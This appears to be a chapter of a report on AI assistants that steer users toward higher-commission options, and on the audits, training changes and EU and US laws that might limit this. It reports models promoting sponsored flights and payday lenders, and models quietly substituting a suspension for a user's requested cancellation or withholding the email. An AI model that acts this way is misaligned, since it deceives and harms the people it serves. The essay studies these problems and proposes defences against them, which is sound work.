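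An auditor needs to find a pattern of recommendations that favour options earning the company more money. *TourMart* (2026) proposes an audit of this kind for companies that sell travel through an assistant. The audit tests the assistant as the company has set it up and produces a single number for how far the assistant steers travellers towards higher-commission options. It also checks for ordinary malfunctions, such as a model that refuses too often or fills in the same template every time, so that the auditor doesn't mistake them for steering.

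A similar audit could test the excuse about the cheap fare. Suppose an auditor opens 100 accounts, each for an invented person with offers in Lisbon and Oslo. Half are busy in the second week of the month and half in the third, and fares are the same for all of them. If the assistant always puts Oslo in the second week, the fare may well be the reason, but if it puts Oslo in whichever week is busy, the fare can't be. An assistant that ignored busy weeks and chose between the two at random would put Oslo in the busy week about 50 times, and would do so 65 or more times in fewer than one in 500 audits. The auditor should count Lisbon as well, because a merely careless assistant would treat both cities alike.

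An audit with invented people would catch a crude rule more easily than one tailored to the individual, because invented people have no old friends to invite and no history of how they cope with night flights. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues used fresh browser profiles without logging in, which kept their comparisons controlled but excluded everything an assistant collects about a user over time. A provider whose assistant steered only users with a long history could pass both kinds of audit.

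### Drift in a person's choices

Another approach looks for effects on the user, regardless of what the assistant did. In *Attractor Inversion*, a paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, George, Iyer and colleagues developed such an audit using two laboratory tasks like those Dezfouli and colleagues had used: choosing between two options, and withholding a response when a rare signal appears.

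The first step is to fit a very small neural network, with four internal units, to the record of a person's choices and rewards, so that it learns to predict her next choice. The network is small enough that one can work out what it would predict if the same event kept repeating, for example if she kept picking one option and getting nothing. The prediction changes for a while and then settles at a value called a *fixed point*, which describes the habit she falls back on.

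In the task with two options, the fixed point for unrewarded picks was −0.24 in ordinary play and +1.11 when a program was steering people. These values are log-odds, where 0 means an even split, so the chance of picking one particular option rose from about 44 percent to 75 percent. In the second task, one fixed point also changed sign, from −2.81 to +1.32, and another split into several unstable ones. The proposed audit calculates each user's fixed point and flags anyone whose value has drifted outside the range found among people nobody is steering.

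The method also predicted who was easy to steer. People's fixed points before any steering correlated at −0.60 with how far they later moved, and the 36 percent who resisted started close to indifferent. An auditor could use this calculation to protect vulnerable users first, but a provider could also use it to choose whom to steer.

The network would be hard to apply to Ana because it needs a long series of similar choices with a known reward after each, and she makes two trips and one decision. It might work better on her restaurant choices after a few years of bookings, but nobody has tested it on anything similar. The normal range would have to come from people whose assistants weren't steering them, which brings back the problem of the baseline. Drift can also have a good cause, like the reluctant friend's new taste for opera, and a flag on an account wouldn't show whether the cause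 was good or bad.

### Records of what the assistant dropped

All these methods try to reconstruct from outside information that the provider could record. An ordinary log records what an assistant did. A more useful one would also list the options it considered and why it rejected each. *Brain API* (2026) compares the two kinds of log for a system that checks an AI agent's proposed actions against a company's policies. It poses six questions that an auditor might ask afterwards, such as what else the system considered. An auditor could answer all six from the fuller log but only two from the ordinary one.

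Such a record would make the silent omission easy to find, because it would show the ten Oslo flights the assistant rejected and the message about dinner it read and left out. The stated reasons would still need checking. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) stresses that, for programs that trade shares, an agent's explanation is only its own account. The survey recommends relying on records the agent doesn't write, such as a broker's confirmation of a sale, and replaying past decisions to see whether the same inputs lead to the same action. If Ana's log said that the Oslo flights were too expensive, an auditor could ask the airline for that day's fares.

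Even a complete and honest log, whether voluntary or required by law, might not reveal that the month was arranged. If someone wrote a rule that favours Lisbon, the log might show better weeks for Oslo that the assistant rejected. But if training shaped the assistant's habits, it may never have considered a plan that put Oslo in a good week, so the log would have no such plan to show. Replaying the request would produce the same bad week. To detect the bias, an auditor would have to give the request to a copy of the assistant trained without the fee, and only the provider could make one.

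## How such influence could be limited

Ana can change what she asks her assistant for, though she can't train a copy of it without the fee. Her provider can change what the assistant shows her and what it learns from, and legislators can give the provider reasons to do so. Most proposed remedies deal with sentences, prices or buttons, and only some would help with a missing flight or a badly chosen week.

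### Asking for a table

When Maier and colleagues repeated the flight experiments, they also tested what a customer could do about sponsored recommendations. They added a short request to the customer's message and changed nothing else.

| What the customer added | Sponsored picks, ten open models | Sponsored picks, two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
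| Ignore instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight at an acceptable time | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

When the customer asked for a table, the open models made about 47 times fewer sponsored picks. The booking company's instruction to serve only the customer lowered GPT-4o's rate of sponsored picks from 45 to 26 percent, while the customer's request for a table lowered it to zero.

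The table itself may explain little of the reduction. The same request also included an instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and on the open models that instruction alone brought the rate down to 2.4 percent. Once a customer has named a criterion, a sponsor has little left to influence. This works well for choosing a flight to Mumbai, as the customers in the experiment were doing, but less well for Ana, who has no such simple criterion to give her assistant for choosing how to live.

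The model also received both flights in every trial, and a model can only tabulate what it receives. If a search program drops the Oslo flights before the model that writes to Ana sees any results, her request for every flight will produce an honest table of flights to Lisbon. She would do better to ask the model how many flights it found to each city and where it looked, because a zero next to Oslo could prompt her to ask why. No such request would recover the dinner, since she would have to know that there was something to ask about.

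For the arranged month, she could ask for two plans in which the cities swap weeks, with the difference in price. If giving Oslo the free weekend costs €40 more, she may gladly pay it, and she no longer has to trust the assistant's claim that the fare decided the schedule. But people seldom ask for a second plan when the first one looks fine. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that their remedy helps only users who know about it, and they want schools to teach it. They also expect price-comparison services to spread, as happened with airfares. Such services would show her that a ticket is expensive, but they wouldn't show her that a week is badly planned.

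### Showing what the assistant left out

The provider is better placed than Ana to reveal an omission because its system can list what it dropped. Her morning digest could end with a line such as "48 messages left out", which opens a list of senders and subjects. Her travel plan could include a note that the assistant found ten flights to Oslo and rejected them all, with a reason specific enough to check. Ana may stop reading such lists after a week, as the student in Ivanković and Moles's example stopped noticing the posters in his cafeteria. Still, she could spot a friend's name in a list of 48 messages much more easily than she could guess that the friend had written.

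A list of exclusions would reveal little about the arranged month, because both trips are on the calendar and the assistant left out a different way of arranging them. A provider could therefore show each plan beside the best alternative that gives the other city the better week. The provider would have to make the assistant produce this alternative, because training may not have taught it to consider one.

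Providers could also ensure that whoever selects the options doesn't profit from what the user chooses. Since the end of 2012, Britain has barred financial advisers from taking commission on the investments they recommend to ordinary savers, so clients pay for the advice themselves. The equivalent for an AI provider would be to charge users a subscription and take no referral fees.

A weaker version keeps the fees but hides them from the part of the system that chooses. In Li's experiment, the recommender had no information about which product was sponsored, but another model's one-sided questions still steered it. An assistant whose training rewarded income may favour Lisbon when it plans Ana's month, even if it has no information about fees at that point. To prevent both problems, the system would also have to keep fees from influencing the questions, the search and the training score.

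### Approving an action without controlling it

An assistant that asks for confirmation before a purchase seems to leave the user in charge. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) tested how much control approval gives people. Each of the 360 participants managed an imaginary $10,000 investment in a startup and worked with an AI assistant on a letter recommending it to others. After the lead investor pulled out, they all decided to withdraw completely, signed a statement explaining why, and told the assistant to write a cancellation letter.

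The researcher scripted the assistant's replies. In one version it wrote the letter. In another it first asked whether the participant wanted to hear its view, and in a third it openly resisted. In a fourth it wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, without pointing out the change. The participant could read the whole letter before choosing whether to send it, ask for changes or hold it back.

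| What the assistant did | Sent a cancellation | Sent a suspension | Sent nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation | 88.3% | 0% | 11.7% |
| Asked first whether to give its view | 60.7% | 0% | 39.3% |
| Openly resisted | 59.6% | 0% | 40.4% |
| Substituted a suspension | 11.7% | 75.0% | 13.3% |

Three quarters of the people who received the substituted letter sent it. They rated their assistant as no more inclined to question their decision or change their minds than people with an obedient assistant rated theirs. Some may have read the letter and preferred it, since 43 percent of people with the obedient assistant also later said they wanted only to suspend. But 11 of the 45 who sent the suspension letter said afterwards that they wanted to cancel.

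Nothing real was at stake for the participants, and the researcher had written the letters. Yang also tested six actual models. They helped a simulated founder think through taking a company public, and the founder then decided against it and asked for an email to the board. Only 9 of 90 replies carried out the decision. In 45, the model withheld the email, and in 36 it wrote one announcing a pause or delay instead. The models seemed to give more weight to the earlier conversation than to the latest instruction. In a related scenario about rehiring an employee, Yang tested five models without any earlier conversation, and they wrote all 130 messages as asked.

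Yang studied steering through text, but the result is also relevant to calendars. Participants had to compare one letter with an instruction they had just given, and most let the difference pass. Ana's comparison is harder because she has to check thirty days of entries against a vague wish to see both cities. Yang recommends that an assistant disclose any material departure from the request outside the document and get explicit approval for it. For Ana, this would mean a separate notice that the two visits differ greatly in their timing and in who would be with her.

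Asking first has a drawback, since fewer people went through with their decision when the assistant offered its view, though some of those who sent nothing may have sensibly reconsidered. Yang suggests pausing only when the stakes are high enough, which is reasonable if designers can tell which decisions those are. Most would pick payments and contracts because these are hard to undo. Ana's first impression of Oslo is also hard to undo, as the game with two squares suggests, but it comes from a calendar entry that she could easily have moved.

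### Changing what training rewards

A provider could stop training its assistant on fees. But even a seemingly harmless score, such as how many suggestions Ana accepts, can reward the assistant for changing her, as in the example of the seaside weekends. Researchers have proposed several ways to remove that reward.

In 2022 Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt proposed *path-specific objectives*. The designers draw a causal influence diagram and mark the parts of the world that the system shouldn't use as a means, such as Ana's preferences. They then score each plan as if those parts were what they would have been under a default plan. The system still earns points for suggestions that suit Ana, but it earns none for changing her preferences so that they are easier to satisfy.

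In the same year, Micah Carroll and three co-authors proposed penalising *induced preference shifts*. Their method uses past records to predict how a new recommender would change its users' preferences, and penalises the recommender when the change falls outside a range the designers consider safe. That range could be based on how preferences would have changed without the system's interference. In tests on simulated users, recommenders trained this way avoided manipulation and still held the users' attention.

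Both methods change the result of that example, in which one seaside suggestion raised Ana's chance of accepting the next one from 0.5 to 0.9. The last column deducts one point for each unit of change in her chance of accepting a seaside trip.

| Suggestions | Ordinary score | Taste held at its default | With a penalty for the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hike, then hike | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Hike, then seaside | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
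| Seaside, then seaside | 1.4 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 | 1.4 − 0.4 = 1.0 |

The hikes now score highest under either method. But the path-specific score only removes the reward for changing Ana's taste; it doesn't discourage changing it by accident. If her probability of accepting the first seaside trip had been 0.65, two seaside trips would score 1.3 with her taste held fixed, so the assistant would suggest them and her taste would change anyway. The method is safest for things that rarely change without a deliberate effort to change them, which may not be true of a person's taste in weekend trips.

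The result also depends on which path the designers block. If they block the one through Ana's preferences, putting Oslo in the accounts week no longer raises the assistant's score, because it works by changing what she thinks of the city. Leaving out a flight without telling her still raises the score, because it affects her choice directly. If the designers blocked that direct path as well, the score would no longer depend on the plan, and the assistant would learn nothing about planning.

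A different weakness of the penalty is that someone has to decide which shifts are safe. Ana is making the two trips in order to change her mind. A fair visit to Oslo might move her a long way from indifference, so a penalty on large shifts would favour two dull visits that left her where she started. Carroll and four co-authors returned to the problem in 2024 and compared eight ways of defining a good outcome for people whose preferences change. Each either permitted influence people would object to or made the system too cautious to be useful.

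In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed a related method called MONA. It trains a system to optimize only one step at a time, and scores each step by a reviewer's judgment of where it is likely to lead rather than by the actual outcome. Ana's assistant would be rewarded for a plan that the reviewer thought sensible, whichever city she later picked. This could prevent the arranged month if the reviewer compares the two visits, but a reviewer who checks entries one by one would see a cheap fare to Oslo and approve it.

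Others have proposed rewarding a system for keeping a person's options open. Yuqing Du and colleagues did this in 2020 using *empowerment*, a measure of how much a person's actions can affect what happens next. In a simple world without chance, it is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the person can bring about. With two job offers she can accept, Ana has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of empowerment. If one offer disappears, she has log₂ 1 = 0 bits. This approach is attractive because the assistant needn't guess which job she wants.

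Unfortunately, the arranged month also scores a full bit, because she can accept either job at the end of it, however Oslo looked to her. The silent omission doesn't change her score either if the measure counts everything she could do, because the airline would still sell her a ticket. It would lower her score only if the measure counted what she is likely to find. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (2025) also describes how an assistant that increases one person's options can reduce those of someone nearby.

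A newer version may help Ana more. In 2025 Evan Ellis and colleagues trained programming assistants to write the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer had a real decision to make. In a small study, 18 people preferred this assistant to a standard one 78 percent of the time. A travel assistant that worked the same way would book the hotels and ask Ana which weeks she wanted. But it would identify decisions by how hard they were to predict, so it would leave fewer of them to her as it got better at predicting her choices.

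### Rules that developers write for their models

Some developers publish rules for how their models should behave, and these rules can cover omissions. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 tells Claude not to create false impressions, whether through false statements, actions, selective emphasis or misleading implication. This rule almost exactly covers the case of the missing flights. The open refusal complies with another rule, which requires Claude to tell users what it can't help with so that they can look elsewhere, even if the company deploying it has restricted what it may do.

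The arranged month is harder to classify. The constitution describes manipulation as influence that exploits psychological weaknesses or otherwise bypasses a person's rational agency, and a careful Ana reasons well throughout. However, it also treats influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign. An assistant could apply that test to what it schedules as easily as to what it says, and the reason for Oslo's week would fail it.

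The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec forbid the assistant to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, including through selective emphasis or omission. They also forbid it to pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal. The second rule is more useful for Ana because it concerns the assistant's motive, so it covers how the assistant plans weeks and guest lists as well as what it says.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets out when a model's abilities call for extra precautions. The September 2025 version added a harmful manipulation threshold for models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm on a large scale. Changing behaviour could include arranging people's surroundings, but a slight bias in a million relocation plans would probably fall below the threshold.

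All these rules apply to the model, which is only one part of an assistant. If a separate program drops the Oslo flights before the model sees them, the model can follow its rules and still send Ana a misleading list. Companies can also rewrite their own rules, which is one reason to want laws.

### The European ban on manipulative AI

The European Union's AI Act has prohibited certain manipulative systems since 2 February 2025, as Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* notes. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits a system only if it meets all of several conditions. The silent omission meets some of these conditions more easily than others.

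| What Article 5(1)(a) requires | The missing flights | The missing dinner |
|---|---|---|
| A subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique | Probably, if the list implied that there were none | Probably, if the digest implied that nobody had written |
| The aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour, by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision | Doubtful, since Ana may notice and ask | More likely, since she has no reason to ask |
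| A decision the person would not otherwise have taken | Hard to prove | Hard to prove |
| Significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it | Probably not | Probably not |

The ban applies even when nobody intended to manipulate, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, so the word "purposefully" wouldn't excuse an assistant that learned the omission in training. The European Commission's guidelines on the ban allow "lawful persuasion", but this has to be transparent and respect individual autonomy, as Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) explains. The provider couldn't easily call the omission lawful persuasion, because nobody told Ana about the fee.

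The third requirement raises the baseline problem again. Suppose 500,000 of a million users would have chosen Lisbon anyway, and the omission leads another 14,000 to choose it. Fewer than 3% of the people who choose Lisbon then do so because of the omission, and Ana can't show that she is one of them. The Act also mentions distorting the behaviour of a group, so a regulator with the provider's records might establish the effect across all users without identifying which of them were affected.

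Showing harm is the biggest obstacle. The guidelines consider, among other things, how severe and reversible the harm is, and Ana has ended up with a good job in a pleasant city. An assistant could do serious damage, however, by leaving cheaper loans off a list it gives to someone in financial distress. When Maier and colleagues told models to promote payday lenders, two OpenAI models did so in all 200 conversations with a user in financial distress, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000.

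While legislators were still negotiating the Act, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman argued in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) that it should protect preferences as well as behaviour, because a system could change what people want now and affect what they do much later. They also proposed that a decision should count as informed only if the person understands how the AI influenced it. Ana's decision would fail that test in both the silent omission and the arranged month. But their definition of deception still requires significant harm, so it would not remove the main obstacle.

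They also wanted to protect traits such as *nudgeability*, meaning how easily choice architecture sways a particular person. The adopted Act has a separate ban on exploiting vulnerabilities, but it covers only those due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, so it doesn't cover how badly Ana copes with night flights. The EU's help desk for the Act has said both bans may be relevant to the design of AI agents, according to Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI*.

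### European consumer law

Other European laws don't require significant harm. Article 25 of the Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that materially impair people's ability to make free and informed decisions, according to William Fry's *World Consumer Rights Day Part 1*. This describes Ana's month quite well, but the rule probably doesn't apply to her assistant. An online platform under the Act spreads its users' information to the public, whereas the assistant draws up a private plan for one person.

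The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 already bans misleading omissions, where a trader leaves out information people need to decide on a purchase. That ban could cover the missing flights, since Ana was shopping for flights, but it could hardly cover the dinner, because nobody was selling it.

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a regulation that would replace the directive and keep the ban on misleading omissions. Article 10 would forbid any trader to run an online interface in a way that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 10 takes its wording from Article 25 but applies to every trader with an online interface. The Commission could fine companies up to 6 percent of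 their worldwide turnover for some infringements.

This would be much easier to apply to an assistant than the AI Act, because a regulator would need to show only that the design was *likely* to have such an effect. The regulator would still have to decide whether arranging a calendar counts as manipulation, which philosophers disagree about. If it relied on economic behaviour instead, the provider could reply that Ana bought the two flights she asked for and that taking a job isn't a purchase. That reply would be weaker if she also paid the relocation firm.

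The proposal also contains the first European rules for AI agents that make contracts for consumers. According to Dolejš's *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, users would have to choose at the start whether to approve every contract, approve only certain kinds, or let the agent make them all. Before a user approves a contract, the agent would have to give her the price and the trader's identity. Christoph Busch, a law professor whose work the Commission drew on, calls these rules the most innovative part of the proposal. A duty to inform consumers is meant to stop agents from becoming "double agents".

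Even if Ana chose the strictest setting, the assistant could still arrange her month, because neither the dinner nor the choice of weeks is a contract that needs her approval. Knowing about the fee would help her more. She would have a reason to look at the calendar again, though she wouldn't know which entries to suspect.

Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who advises European Digital Rights, a network of campaigning groups, welcomes much of the proposal in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* but objects that it leaves too much of the work to users. The same objection applies to the settings for agents, since they protect people who choose them carefully and keep paying attention. Meineck (2026), in *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist*, also finds the proposal too weak, including on personalised advertising. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing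 the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, leave open how well it would protect people who use AI agents. The proposal isn't law yet, and neither the European Parliament nor the member states' governments have taken a position. As drafted, it would apply a year after entering into force.

### Enforcement in the United States

American regulators have mostly pursued designs that trap people in payments. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations that it had enrolled people in Prime subscriptions without their consent and made it hard to cancel. Two months earlier, a federal appeals court had struck down the commission's general "click-to-cancel" rule on procedural grounds. These cases involve sludge and hidden terms, the practices Sunstein would have a legal right against manipulation cover first.

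An older case is closer to Ana's. LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products, told visitors that its rankings were objective. In 2020 the Federal Trade Commission accused it of selling the positions, and the company settled for $350,000. The loans it listed were real, so the deception lay in their order together with the company's claim about how it chose that order. American law on deception also covers omissions that are likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to her choice, and it doesn't require significant harm. The silent omission might therefore be easier to challenge in the United States than under the AI Act.

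The United States once regulated the order in which travel agents saw flights. In the early 1980s agents booked through computer systems that airlines owned, and the owners put their own flights near the top. Agents often booked from the first screen. In 1984 the government banned ranking flights by airline, so the systems had to use neutral criteria such as departure time or price. The government let the rules lapse in 2004, after the airlines had sold most of their stakes in the systems. The rules suited flights because everyone could agree on a few neutral ways to order them. A month of visits and dinners has no neutral order, so a similar rule for assistants could cover Ana's list of flights but not the rest of her plan.

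### A legal duty of loyalty

A duty of loyalty doesn't require a neutral order, because the test is whose interests the arrangement serves. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has argued that companies holding people's personal data should owe them duties like those of doctors and lawyers, and Genasci Smith and colleagues want similar duties for the companies behind AI assistants. In 2019, Lina Khan and David Pozen objected to Balkin's idea on the grounds that a company's directors already owe loyalty to its shareholders, whose profits may depend on exploiting users. This objection is strong for a business that relies on advertising, but weaker for an assistant whose users pay for it, since the company can earn its money by serving them.

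In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed requiring brokers and investment advisers to find any technology that put the firm's interests ahead of its customers' and to eliminate or neutralise the effect. The rule would have covered the order of a list or the timing of a prompt as well as written or spoken advice. Critics complained that its definition of technology was so broad that it could include a spreadsheet, and the commission withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

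The law of trusts suggests a narrower rule. A trustee who makes an unauthorised profit from the position must usually hand it over, even if the trust lost nothing. In the English case *Boardman v Phipps* (1966), a trust's solicitor used what he learned in that role to make a profitable investment. He had acted honestly and the trust gained too, but the court still made him give up his profit, apart from payment for his work. He could have kept it only with the informed consent of the people he was acting for.

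Under such a rule, Ana's provider could keep the relocation fee only if it had told her about the fee and she had agreed. She wouldn't need to prove that the assistant had steered her, that Oslo would have suited her better or that the calendar was manipulative. A court would need only the record of the payment, which would be in both companies' accounts.
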